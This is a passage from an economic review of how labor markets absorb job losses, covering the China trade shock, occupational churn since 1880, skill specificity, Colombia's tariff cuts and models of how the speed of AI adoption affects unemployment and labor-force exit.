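The most direct challenge to this account is the claim that service jobs replaced the lost factory jobs much sooner. In *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), Bloom, Handley and colleagues used confidential census records of individual workplaces from 1997 to 2007 and found that, on average, growth in service jobs offset the manufacturing job losses in exposed zones. An earlier version, *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (2019), reported "no evidence that Chinese import competition generated net job losses".

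Much of the shift took place within companies. A firm might stop making its product in the United States and buy it from China, while hiring more American designers, managers and wholesale staff. About 40% of the loss of manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity from production to services. If a plant of 200 people closes its assembly line and keeps 80 engineers, official statistics record a loss of 200 manufacturing jobs, even though 80 of those people still work there. Nearly all of the growth in service jobs was at workplaces that paid well for their industry.

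This is a strong objection to treating every lost factory job as a lost job. It reveals less about what happened to factory workers, because workplace records can't show whether a company's new designers used to work on its assembly line. The linked worker records suggest that they mostly did not. If a factory became a design office and kept its staff, those records would show the staff moving from manufacturing to services, and few factory workers made that move. However, Autor and colleagues left out the zone containing Silicon Valley, where companies were likely to make this change, because its growth was so unusual.

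The two groups also disagree about timing. Bloom and colleagues found that services had offset the losses by 2007, but in the linked records, services had replaced only about 60% of lost factory jobs by 2010. Bloom and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier research to how they classified industries, scaled imports and chose a starting year. They say none of these choices is necessarily wrong. Because the average depends so much on such technical choices, it does not securely support either claim.

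Both groups agree on which places did badly. Bloom and colleagues found large gains in services on the West Coast and in big cities, where many people had degrees. They found little shift into services in much of the South and Midwest, where few people had degrees and many worked in factories.

### National gains and cheaper goods

Trade with China could have hurt some towns and still made the country richer. The economists Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro modeled the American economy, with workers able to change industries and move between states, but with some difficulty. In their model, the surge in imports raises average welfare by 0.20%, and most workers who need to move do so within about 13 years.

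That gain is plausible but small, and adjustment took longer than the model predicts. Employment rates in exposed zones were still low 18 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Models of this kind also understate how unevenly the losses fell. In one, the effects on income vary only a quarter as much from zone to zone as Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated from actual incomes, even though the model does not let workers leave their region.

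Lower prices matter more. Autor, Dorn and Hanson cite an estimate implying that trade with China lowered American consumer prices by about 1.25%. At that rate, a family spending $40,000 a year would save about $500, and tens of millions of families benefited. The researchers calculated how many commuting zones would still have lost income on average after allowing for national gains of different sizes.

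| Assumed national gain | Zones that lost overall | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (typical of the models) | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% (twice that) | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% (the estimate from prices) | 82 | 6.3% |

The table supports both sides. If prices fell by as much as the highest estimate, the great majority of Americans lived in places that gained overall, but about one in sixteen lived in places that became poorer on average. These counts are rough because the estimate of local income losses behind them falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A place that gained overall could still contain many factory workers who lost far more in wages than the $500 a year they saved on cheaper goods.

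Cheaper imports also help companies that use them as parts or materials. A builder who pays less for windows may win more contracts and pay the crew more. Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2026), in *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock*, found that cheaper supplies raised the earnings of exposed workers outside manufacturing, relative to less exposed ones. This benefit outweighed the harm to these workers from competition, and their earnings advantage grew over time.

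This is good evidence that trade with China helped many American workers. But the gains were smaller for workers who earned less or had joined their firm recently, and manufacturing workers did not share them. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo reported that people who started in manufacturing suffered large, lasting losses. These losses were made worse because their employers' suppliers and customers were often losing business to China too.

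*The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, summarizes a study which found that cheaper Chinese parts created more jobs at American firms than imports destroyed, so total employment rose. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson cite work that found little change in employment in American industries whose suppliers faced Chinese competition. National models of the import surge also disagree with one another, and its effect on total American employment remains unsettled.

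Machines might soon have replaced some of these workers even without Chinese imports, but the zones most exposed to imports were mostly not the ones most exposed to automation. Technology also did not suddenly speed up after 2001, when the factory jobs began to disappear. Even if the jobs would have disappeared eventually, a slower decline would have let more workers reach retirement first.

### Germany, Japan and the role of exports

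Chinese imports also reduced factory employment in exposed regions of many other rich countries, including France, Spain, Italy, Norway and Australia. National losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, where imports from China soared while exports to China grew far less. American imports of Chinese manufactured goods rose by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, about four times as much as exports to China.

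Germany bought large amounts of labor-intensive goods from China, but it also sold China many more cars and machine tools. Exporting regions gained jobs, while those that competed with imports lost them. A German who lost a job making toys had a better chance than an American of finding other factory work, at least if he could reach the regions that were hiring. Switzerland also limited its losses by selling more to China.

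In Japan, even areas that specialized in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of the imports were parts and materials for Japanese factories, which were also exporting more. In a comparison of several countries, cheaper inputs from China created many jobs in Germany too, but not in the United States, Britain or France.

In Germany and Japan, new demand came in or near the industries that were losing work, so growing employers could use some of the same skills. In American factory towns, the new jobs mostly came later, in health care, schools and shops, and went to different people. But German exports did not fully protect workers in industries that competed with China, and their earnings grew more slowly than those of comparable Germans in other industries.

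## What the four episodes share and where they differ

Jobs disappeared at very different speeds in the four episodes, but the fastest decline did not do the most harm. Relative to total employment, routine jobs shrank about twice as fast after 1979 as factory jobs did under Chinese competition, yet the places most exposed to Chinese imports fared worse than those that had specialized in routine work.

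| Episode | Jobs lost | Years | Loss per year | Whole economy | Places | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | Farmers: 2.9% of working men. Craftsmen: no good estimate | 1910–1940 | 0.1 points | No clean test, because of the Depression | Mostly passed | Icemen failed; no good estimate for craftsmen |
| Telephone switchboards | 0.8% of women's jobs | 1919–1940 | 0.04 points | Too small to tell | Passed, with some uncertainty | Failed |
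| Computers | 14% of all jobs | 1979–2012 | 0.4 points | Passed | Narrowly passed | Americans failed; the average Swede nearly passed |
| Chinese imports | 1.1% to 1.5% of all jobs | 2000–2007 | 0.2 points | Unsettled | Number of jobs recovered; employment rate probably did not | Failed |

These rates are rough, and they count different things. The electrification row covers only the fall in farming that Gaggl and colleagues attribute to power lines. The switchboard figure is based on multiplying operators' 2% share of working women by the 60% of telephones on dial service in 1940, with the assumption that each switch to dial eliminated two thirds of the operators' jobs. The computer row includes every sales, office and production job that disappeared, including some lost to imports. For Chinese imports, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) estimates a loss of 1.5 to 2 million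 manufacturing jobs by 2007. Comparisons between commuting zones imply a larger loss by 2019.

### Occupational churn since 1880

A longer series makes it possible to judge whether any of these rates was unusual. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured *occupational churn*, the total change in occupations' shares of employment over a period. They sorted American workers into 20 broad groups, took the change in each group's share over a decade, ignored whether it was a rise or a fall, and added up the results. With only three groups, the sum might look like this:

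| | Share at start | Share at end | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Factory work | 35% | 36% | 1 point |
| Office work | 25% | 29% | 4 points |
| **Churn** | | | **10 points** |

Shares add up to 100%, so total gains equal total losses. A churn of 10 points therefore means a net 5% of jobs shifted from one group to another.

The longest shift was out of farming, whose share of jobs fell by roughly 4 percentage points per decade between 1880 and 1970. Farm machinery also spread slowly. Steam engines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive from the 1860s, but farms finished mechanizing only after gasoline tractors arrived in the late 1910s and early 1920s. The blue-collar share of jobs then fell at about the same rate as farming's had, between 1960 and 2010. Routine jobs also declined at that rate, though many of them were blue-collar jobs.

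Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15% to 8% as cars and trucks replaced railroads. Office and professional jobs grew quickly. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest that Deming and colleagues measured, even though many people at the time feared that robots would soon take their jobs. According to Marketplace's *Job churn has been at historic lows. AI could change that* (2024), a 2017 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also found churn at historic lows, based on 165 years of data.

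The period of low churn seems to have ended around 2019. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and from 2010 to 2024 it was slightly higher still. The jump looks larger than it is because the later figures cover longer periods. If occupations' shares drift steadily in one direction, 14 years will produce over 50% more churn than nine.

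Some of the changes behind the jump are large. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added more than 19 million. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Job polarization also stopped. Between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4.

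Deming and colleagues suspect that AI contributed to the retail decline, because online stores had used it since the mid-2010s to recommend products and manage stock. But the pandemic also closed shops and restaurants and sent office workers home, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last. Later evidence is mixed. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* (2026) reports that 38.5% of people switching jobs moved to a different job category, up from 35% in 2019. *The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an upbeat assessment by Goldman Sachs economists, based on the mismatch between workers and available jobs.

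### What national churn hides

The entire surge of Chinese imports took place during the period with the lowest occupational churn on record. Even if all of the 1.5 to 2 million lost factory jobs had been replaced by jobs in other occupational groups, churn would have risen by only 2 or 3 points.

Suppose a country has 100 towns with 1,000 jobs each, half in factories and half in services. One town loses 300 factory jobs, and the other 99 gain 300 service jobs between them. National churn is 0.6 points, too small to notice. The town that lost the factory jobs has 30% fewer jobs, and its churn is 43 points.

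Churn is measured across broad occupational groups, so it misses some job changes. A telephone operator who became a typist would add nothing to churn, because both jobs belong to the office and administrative group. Churn also doesn't capture pay cuts or changes within a job, and people who give up work for good eventually drop out of the figures. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since large language models arrived, job switching has fallen more among workers with high exposure to AI than among others. Those workers have become more likely to change what they do within the same job.

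Low churn is good evidence that the national mix of jobs was changing slowly, but weak evidence that displaced workers were doing well, because it doesn't show who moved into the growing occupations.

### Why older men moved into factory work but not computer-intensive work

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the growth of factory occupations after 1900 with the growth of computer-intensive occupations after 1980. They used census data on men aged 16 to 64 and gave each occupation an exposure score. For the early period, the score was the share of the occupation's workers who were in manufacturing in 1900. For the later one, it depended on how much the industries that employed the occupation in 1980 spent on information and communications technology. They then estimated, for each later census year,

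*growth in employment* = *b* × *exposure* + constant

where *b* is the extra growth in an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. They estimated it separately for men under 30 and for men aged 30 to 64. The table converts the results, which the researchers give in logarithms, into percentages.

| Extra employment growth in exposed occupations | After 20 years | After about 40 years |
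|---|---|---|
| Factory work from 1900, men under 30 | 18% | 23% |
| Factory work from 1900, men 30 and over | 13% | 18% |
| Computer-intensive work from 1980, men under 30 | 5% (not significant) | 15% |
| Computer-intensive work from 1980, men 30 and over | 2% (not significant) | 6% (not significant) |

In the early period, younger and older workers both moved quickly into the growing occupations. This holds among US-born men alone, so it does not simply reflect immigrants arriving to work in factories. For twenty years after 1980, hardly anyone moved into the growing occupations, and after that mainly younger workers did.

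The age groups contain different people at each date, which complicates the comparison. Most men aged 30 to 64 in 1920 were already of working age in 1900, but few men that age in 1940 had been. The 20-year figures are therefore better evidence about incumbents. Adão and colleagues also followed men born in the same year from one census to the next. Differences between these birth cohorts accounted for 97% of the variation in how fast men moved into computer-intensive occupations, but only 36% of the variation for factory occupations, where men of all ages tended to move at the same time.

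Pay followed a different path in each period. The pay advantage of manufacturing hardly changed between 1900 and the mid-1920s. After 1980, relative wages in computer-intensive occupations rose within ten years, long before employment did, and then slipped back after 2000. The quick rise in wages helps to rule out the slow spread of computers as the simple explanation for the delay in employment. If employers had wanted more of these workers only gradually, wages would have risen gradually too. The pattern suggests that employers wanted more workers at once and could not find them.

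The wage rise is better established than its timing. With occupations ranked instead by how much mental work they involved, relative wages were still about 15% higher in 2019 and showed no sign of returning to their starting level.

### Skill specificity

Adão and colleagues explain the contrast by *skill specificity*, meaning how different the skills needed in the growing jobs are from those used in the rest of the economy. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and mental tasks, and measured the distance between two occupations as

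*D* = Σ *x* log(*x*/*x*′)

where *x* is a task's share of the first occupation and *x*′ is its share of the second, added up over the three kinds of task. Imagine a farm laborer whose work is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% mental. A machine operator's mix might be 40%, 50% and 10%, which gives a distance of 0.09 from the laborer. An engineer with a mix of 10%, 20% and 70% would be at a distance of 1.10. By this measure, the factory occupations that grew after 1900 were no further from other work than the average occupation was, while the computer-intensive ones were further away.

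Their model then shows how this distance could produce both patterns. Workers who already have a trade can change jobs but keep the skills they have. Young people choose their skills when they start work, based on what they expect each kind of job to pay for the rest of their lives. For any generation, the supply of labor to the growing occupations, relative to others, changes by

*ηω* + *φq*

where *ω* is the change in relative pay today and *q* is the change in expected relative pay over a whole career, as seen by someone just starting out. *η* measures how readily people switch with the skills they have, and *φ* how readily newcomers learn different ones. If *η* is 3, a 10% rise in relative pay brings in about 30% more labor at once. If *η* is zero, it brings in none.

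When a new technology arrives and older workers' skills transfer easily, they fill the new jobs straight away. Pay therefore rises little, and young people have no special reason to choose the new work. When skills do not transfer, the openings stay unfilled and pay jumps. Young people then train for the work because it pays well, but employment can grow only as fast as they replace older workers. Skills that do not transfer therefore slow the adjustment and widen the gap between generations.

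With *η* at zero, the model closely reproduces the computer period. It implies that people already working in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the eventual shift in employment during their lives. With *η* at 3, they would miss about a quarter, and the welfare loss from slow adjustment would be a third smaller.

The theory is more persuasive about direction than about size. To match the two periods, the researchers moved *η* from zero to infinity, and they acknowledge they have not shown that task distance accounts for all of that difference. The link between computer use and task distance is only marginally significant. Because they lacked older data, they took the tasks of occupations in 1900 from a government handbook published in 1977, assuming that jobs which involved relatively more mental work in 1980 had also done so in 1900.

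The measure of computer use is also odd. It tracks what an industry buys rather than what a worker does, so teachers, clergy and hairdressers are among its ten most exposed occupations. Census occupations are so broad that a man could learn a very different job without appearing to change occupations. Wars, immigration limits and the Depression also affected factory work before 1940. Measuring exposure by an industry's use of electrical equipment, or including only white men, changes the main results little, but neither check can remove the effect of a war that raised demand for machinists everywhere. The study leaves out women, who held most of the clerical jobs that computers eliminated.

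A more basic limit is that the study follows growing occupations, and the men who moved into them may not have been displaced. A farmhand who took a factory job in 1910 counts as a success, but a craftsman whose trade had disappeared may not appear in the study.

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans in shrinking occupations with high exposure to AI were 5.2 times more likely to move into another shrinking occupation than into a growing one, and nearly 70% moved down or sideways. Skill specificity would predict this if people look for work similar to their old job and similar jobs decline together. But the ratio would also be high if shrinking occupations had more openings, for example because they were larger.

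### Does absorption depend on the young?

These results suggest the general hypothesis that labor markets adjust to job losses mainly through young people starting work, who avoid the shrinking occupations, while older workers stay in them, retire or take worse jobs.

Telephone switchboards and Chinese imports both fit the pattern of adjustment across generations. After a city switched to dial telephones, young women found other work, while operators over 25 lost jobs and pay. Autor and colleagues call the recovery of places exposed to Chinese imports "generational".

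Estimates also suggest that workers hit by Chinese imports were slower to leave disrupted jobs than workers in routine jobs were. Lehr and Restrepo estimated that 2.7% of workers a year moved out of disrupted routine jobs, compared with only 1.8% of workers hit by Chinese imports. The rate was 3% after Colombia cut its tariffs sharply in 1990. At 1.8% a year, 70% of the original workers would still be in disrupted jobs after 20 years if none retired. About 2% of workers reach retirement each year, so retirement would empty these jobs about as fast as moves to other work. These rates come from fitting a model to lost earnings, so someone who changed jobs but never regained comparable pay may count as not having moved.

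Other cases do not fit. Men over 30 moved into factory occupations after 1900 nearly as readily as younger men. In Sweden, most of the adjustment to declining occupations came from mid-career workers changing occupation. For more than thirty years, French workers without degrees moved steadily from routine jobs into professional and technical ones. Even in the American towns hit by Chinese imports, most of the original factory workers were employed in 2019.

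Young people have not always done well either. Some less-educated young Americans missed out on routine jobs, and some girls waited tables after a cutover. Being young helps only if decent jobs are available and newcomers can get the training for them.

The hypothesis is also too easy to confirm. Everyone has to choose a first job, but most people in mid-career stay in the same occupation in any given year, so new workers will account for much of any shift between occupations, even if the shift harms no one. If a bank stops hiring clerks and keeps the existing ones until they retire, all of the adjustment comes from the young and no clerk is worse off. The hiring statistics may look much the same if the bank lays off half its clerks instead.

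The evidence better supports a narrower version: displaced workers usually find work again, but they tend to regain comparable work only when the growing jobs use skills they already have. The hand spinners who took up weaving in the 1780s, the men who entered factories after 1900, and the operators, few of whom became typists, all fit this version. The icemen are a counterexample, because losing an established job or business hurt them badly even though they had little special skill to lose.

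### Strong demand, more schooling and concentrated losses

A strong economy could explain many of the successes without any difference between generations. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when jobs were mostly plentiful, whereas cutovers reduced young women's employment in the cities the Depression hit hardest. The American Enterprise Institute's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock* argues that the 2008 financial crisis probably made it much harder for workers to change industries after the import surge.

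Demand matters, but it does not explain who moved. Older men entered factory occupations over a period that ended in the Depression, but older men did not enter computer-intensive occupations during the boom of the late 1990s. Towns exposed to Chinese imports were already losing employment between 2000 and 2007, when national unemployment averaged about 5%. The evidence on 1940 to 1970 is also weaker than it looks, because we cannot tell from churn whether railroad workers and farmers regained their pay.

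Schooling is a good explanation for why some young workers did well. Feigenbaum and Gross note that women born in 1890 averaged just over eight years of school and those born in 1925 nearly eleven. A girl who finished high school could take a typing job that her mother could not have done. Cutovers also took years to prepare, which may have given girls time to change their plans. Decades later, college graduates accounted for most of the job growth in areas hit by Chinese imports.

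But more schooling for the young does little for a 45-year-old worker. Adão and colleagues tested this by making it much easier for newcomers in their model to learn new skills. More young workers moved into the growing occupations, but older workers still did not. Easier schooling therefore cannot explain why older men entered factory work after 1900.

The concentration of job losses explains more about how places fared. A cutover eliminated few enough jobs in each city that other local employers could make up for them. Computers affected far more workers, but those workers were spread across nearly every industry and region. In factory towns such as North Hickory, laid-off workers were looking for jobs at the same time as many of their neighbors. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* describes towns in the Midwest and South where new jobs never replaced the lost ones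 and people stopped looking for work.

The geographic concentration of job losses fits the differences between places in the four episodes better than the national rate of job loss does. It explains less about incumbents, because operators and icemen worked in towns all over the country and still ended up worse off. But concentration may have made incumbents' losses larger. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that disruption lowered lifetime welfare by 1% to 3% for workers in routine jobs and by 9.5% to 12% for workers hit by Chinese imports, who made up only 1.6% of the American workforce. Their model does not distinguish between places, so it cannot show how much of the gap arose because so many workers hit by imports lost their jobs in the same places.

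## How fast displacement can run before absorption fails

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job if employers cut jobs no faster than workers retire. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. An occupation that halves in 25 years shrinks by about 2.8% a year, so retirement covers nearly all of the decline even in the first year. One that halves in ten years shrinks by 6.9% a year, and one that halves in five years by 13.9%.

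Take an occupation that starts with 1,000 workers, 25 of whom retire each year:

| Years to halve | Yearly decline | Jobs cut | Retirements | Workers who must leave some other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.8% | 500 | 625 | Almost none |
| 10 | 6.9% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 13.9% | 500 | 125 | 375 |

Real occupations differ in the ages of their workers. If everyone in a new occupation is between 25 and 45, nobody will reach 65 for another 20 years, so retirement gives no protection until then. An occupation that has been declining for decades has many older workers and can shrink faster through retirement. Some workers also quit for other reasons, as telephone operators did in large numbers, though people quit less when other jobs are scarce. Retirement protects only current workers. The 500 jobs are still gone, so young people who would have taken them have to start somewhere else.

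Retirement also can't prevent pay from falling. The routine share of American jobs fell by only about 0.8% of its level each year between 1979 and 2012, well below the rate of retirement, yet routine workers fell far behind in pay. Some routine occupations shrank much faster than the group, but many workers stayed in routine jobs while the pay for that work declined. For them, the speed that mattered was how quickly they could move into other work.

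### How quickly workers leave disrupted jobs

Lehr and Restrepo estimated this speed with a model that has no unemployment. A worker whose job a machine can do keeps working, but cannot earn more than the machine costs, so pay falls as the machine gets cheaper. Each year a constant share of the workers still in these disrupted jobs, the *reallocation rate*, moves to work that the technology has not affected. If the rate is *α*, the share of the original workers still in disrupted jobs after *t* years is

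e^(−*αt*)

and half of them have left after 0.69/*α* years. The table shows what their three estimates, all inferred from lost pay, imply. Its last column adds their assumption that another 2% of workers retire each year.

| | Reallocation rate | Years until half have moved | Years until half have moved or retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs, United States | 2.7% | 26 | 15 |
| Chinese imports, United States | 1.8% | 39 | 18 |
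| Tariff cuts, Colombia | 3% | 23 | 14 |

This suggests a rough limit on how fast an occupation can shrink. If 2% of its workers retire each year and another 2% to 3% move to unaffected work, it can lose 4% to 5% of its jobs a year without a growing number of displaced workers failing to find new work. At that rate, an occupation halves in roughly 14 to 18 years, so halving in ten years would exceed the limit.

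The limit is soft. Even a decline within it can be painful, because all three rates come from episodes in which workers lost a lot. Workers might also move faster if staying became much worse. Lehr and Restrepo allow for this in one version of their model, where people decide how hard to try to leave. But no one has measured how much the rate would rise in a faster disruption, and the rate could fall if too many people tried to leave at once.

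### Colombia's sudden tariff cuts

Colombia cut its trade barriers faster than its workers could adjust. Before the cuts, tariffs and other barriers together worked like a tax of about 75% on imported manufactured goods, and close to 120% on clothes and shoes. President César Gaviria's government first planned to lower them gradually. But officials worried that firms would not take a slow reform seriously and that opponents would stop it halfway, so they made most of the cuts in two years. By 1992 the barriers were equivalent to a tax of about 25% in most manufacturing industries. Imports rose from 10% of national output in 1989 to 15% in 1993.

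Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if 3% of disrupted workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, Colombia should have made a large tariff cut at once and spread the rest over decades. In 2020, tariffs would still have been 1% to 5% above their final level. The actual timetable would have been right only if 20% of disrupted workers had moved each year, which would have moved half of them in three and a half years instead of 23.

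The Colombian rate is the least certain of the three because Lehr and Restrepo had no records that followed the workers. They relied on an earlier finding that when an industry's tariff fell by 10 percentage points, the extra pay its workers earned over similar workers elsewhere fell by about 1%. That extra pay would not have fallen if workers could have left at once.

Even in the model, a slower reform would have helped only modestly. The cuts lowered lifetime welfare by 10% to 12% for disrupted workers, who made up 3.4% of the workforce, and raised it by 2.4% for everyone else. The best gradual timetable would have reduced the disrupted workers' losses by 1 to 2 percentage points and everyone else's gains by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Because everyone else outnumbered the disrupted workers by about 28 to one, the case for going slower depends on giving extra weight to people who have become poorer.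 The calculation also assumes that the government could have kept a promise to complete the reform over 30 years, which Colombian officials doubted.

### Low reallocation rates and a million layoffs a month

These rates look implausibly low compared with ordinary turnover in the American labor market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reports that employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, while 3.3 million quit and employers hired 5.4 million. That pace would mean about 19 million layoffs a year, and unemployment would rise sharply if most of those people could not find work.

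Most workers who lose a job can look for the same kind of job again. A cook whose restaurant closes can apply to other restaurants, where his experience still counts. The reallocation rate covers a harder move, from work that is losing value everywhere to work that isn't. The rate also reflects pay. If a laid-off typist becomes a cashier within two months but never earns as much again, the government counts one layoff and one hire, but in Lehr and Restrepo's estimate she counts much as if she had never left typing.

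Ordinary turnover can still make absorption easier. Pilossoph (2012), in *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor Reallocation*, argues that a shift in jobs between industries may hardly change the total number of people who move, because workers are always moving in both directions. For example, if 100 people a year move from factories to hospitals and 100 move from hospitals to factories, the economy can shift 20 jobs a year to hospitals with 110 people moving to hospitals and 90 to factories. The total number of moves is still 200.

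In this example, the adjustment can continue until all 200 movers are going to hospitals. A faster shift than that requires more people to move. The argument covers only the number of movers, not their pay or age, so it is weakest where the earlier episodes did the most damage. A hospital may fill all 110 openings with young people who have the right training, while a 50-year-old machinist stays where he is.

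### What speed does to unemployment

A simple calculation shows how the pace of displacement affects unemployment. Suppose that a technology displaces 10% of all workers at a steady pace over *T* years, and that displaced workers find or retrain into new jobs at a yearly *re-employment rate* of *r*. The number out of work then changes each year by

new displacement − *r* × number out of work

and by the end of the *T* years, displacement has added this much to the unemployment rate:

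(10% / *T*) / *r* × (1 − e^(−*rT*))

At a rate of 0.5 a year, a displaced worker is out of work for two years on average. Most laid-off Americans find work sooner than that in normal times, but people who have to learn a new occupation may well need that long. The rate is only an illustration, so the table also shows a rate of 0.2, or five years on average. The last column accounts for retirement. It assumes that a group of occupations employing 20% of all workers loses half its jobs, and that 2.5% of the group's workers retire each year.

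| Years over which 10% of jobs disappear | Added unemployment, rate of 0.5 | Added unemployment, rate of 0.2 | Rate of 0.5, after retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | None |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 4.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 5.2 points | 7.5 points | 4.4 points |

The same job losses would be barely noticeable if spread over 40 years but would resemble a severe recession if they happened within three years. The calculation leaves out all other effects, such as customers spending less because their neighbors are out of work, or firms expanding because their costs have fallen.

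The re-employment rate measures how quickly people who are out of work find any job, while the reallocation rate measures how quickly workers move into unaffected work, usually from a job that is losing value. Confusing the two gives absurd results. A re-employment rate of 2.7% a year would leave 8.8 of the 10 points out of work after ten years, and nothing like that happened in any of the four episodes.

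If no one retired, faster displacement would raise peak unemployment but not the total time people spend out of work. Suppose 10 million of a country's 100 million workers lose their jobs and are out of work for two years on average. That adds up to 20 million years of unemployment, whether the layoffs take three years or 40. Slower displacement reduces this total if more of the workers retire before their jobs disappear.

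Fast displacement does more harm if the re-employment rate falls when many people are searching at once. If a rush of layoffs halved the rate to 0.25, the three-year case would raise unemployment by 7.0 percentage points instead of 5.2, and the average displaced worker would be out of work for four years. The telephone cutovers during the Depression and the factory towns hit by Chinese imports give some reason to expect the rate to fall, but neither shows how quickly it falls as more people search.

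### When workers give up

Some displaced workers stop looking altogether. The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, built a model of AI adoption to study how speed affects them. It assumes that AI will eventually automate a fixed share of jobs, *s*, and that only the pace is uncertain. Adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts slowly, speeds up as firms copy each other, and levels off when few are left to adopt. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, it grows each year by

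*κa*(1 − *a*)

where *κ* sets the speed. The number of workers displaced each year is *s* times this amount. Since *a*(1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half, displacement peaks at the midpoint, at

*s* × *κ*/4

Doubling the speed doubles the peak. The total number of displaced workers stays the same.

Displaced workers either retrain and find other work, at a rate *ρ*, or leave the labor force for good, at a rate *μ*. The number searching or retraining, *U*, and the number who have given up, *D*, change each year by

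change in *U* = displacement − (*ρ* + *μ*)*U*

change in *D* = *μU*

This is the calculation from the previous section with a second way out of unemployment. The rate at which people give up is not constant. In Levy Yeyati's main example it is

*μ* = 0.02 + 0.12*q* − 0.15*w*

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *w* is pay in the jobs AI cannot do, relative to its starting level of 1, and *q* is the number of newly displaced workers for each one who finishes retraining. At the starting wage, with as many people arriving as finishing, nobody gives up. If twice as many arrive as finish, 11% of those waiting give up each year.

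Pay falls as retrained workers crowd into the remaining jobs, so retraining becomes less worthwhile and more people quit. Lorentzen (2024) provides some independent support for this part of the model, finding that a shock to one sector affects wages in the sectors its workers move to, and then sets off further moves between sectors the shock did not directly affect.

Levy Yeyati compares a slow and a fast transition. In both, AI eventually automates 35% of jobs and displaced workers retrain at a rate of 0.2 a year.

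| | Slow (*κ* = 0.15) | Fast (*κ* = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Year of the peak | 20 | 3 |
| Share of people in the labor force at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Pay in jobs AI cannot do, relative to the start | 80% | 85% |

About one displaced worker in five permanently gives up looking for work in the slow transition, and about two in five do in the fast one. Pay ends up higher in the fast transition because more people have given up, leaving fewer to compete for the remaining jobs. The fast transition would therefore seem better to anyone who looked only at the wages of people still working.

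For the first 33 years in the model, fast adoption puts more people into the jobs AI cannot do, and pay in those jobs is lower than under slow adoption. After that, both differences reverse. Total labor income over a century differs by only 0.7% between the two, so nearly all of the harm in the model comes from people leaving the labor force.

### How much of this depends on the assumptions

The model is a good explanation of how rapid displacement could do lasting damage, but weak evidence that it will, because three of the model's assumptions favor that result.

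Levy Yeyati's basic version leaves out productivity gains. It assumes that AI makes nothing cheaper, so customers have no savings to spend and employers have no new reason to hire. Each retrained worker can then only push down the pay of the others. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that ignoring output growth exaggerates both the fall in pay and the number of workers who give up, and that these effects may fade or reverse once the gains arrive.

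The basic model also leaves out new kinds of work. An extension adds this new-task effect and lets new tasks appear at their own speed. Pay then falls only if retrained workers arrive faster than new tasks do. There must also be enough new tasks in the end, however quickly they appear, so the answer still depends on a number that nobody knows in advance.

The third assumption is that people who give up looking for work never return. Some don't, but American factory workers exposed to Chinese imports closed most of their employment gap between 2010 and 2019, so a long absence isn't necessarily permanent. If discouraged workers come back when jobs are plentiful, a fast transition causes a deep but temporary slump in participation.

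The measure of congestion is also odd. Levy Yeyati describes a retraining system with limited capacity, but in the equations each person's chance of retraining is the same however many others are waiting. Crowding matters only through *q*, the ratio of new arrivals to people finishing. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs each year and a fifth of those waiting finish retraining. If 500 are already waiting, 100 finish and *q* is 1. If only 50 are waiting, 10 finish and *q* is 10. In the model, the short queue is therefore ten times more congested than the long one. In effect, *q* measures how fast the queue is growing, and people in a long but stable queue feel no pressure from its length. A model with a fixed number of training places might still show that fast displacement does harm, but the size of the harm would differ.

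The automated share is also fixed, so any difference in outcomes must come from speed. But in practice a slower rollout could change how much firms eventually automate, for instance by giving them time to find ways for workers and AI to work together. It could also delay discoveries that would have created jobs.

In the model, the share of people who eventually give up rises smoothly with the speed of adoption, from 3% when adoption takes most of a century to 15% when it takes less than four years. The share climbs most steeply at low speeds and levels off at high ones, so there is no speed at which absorption suddenly fails.

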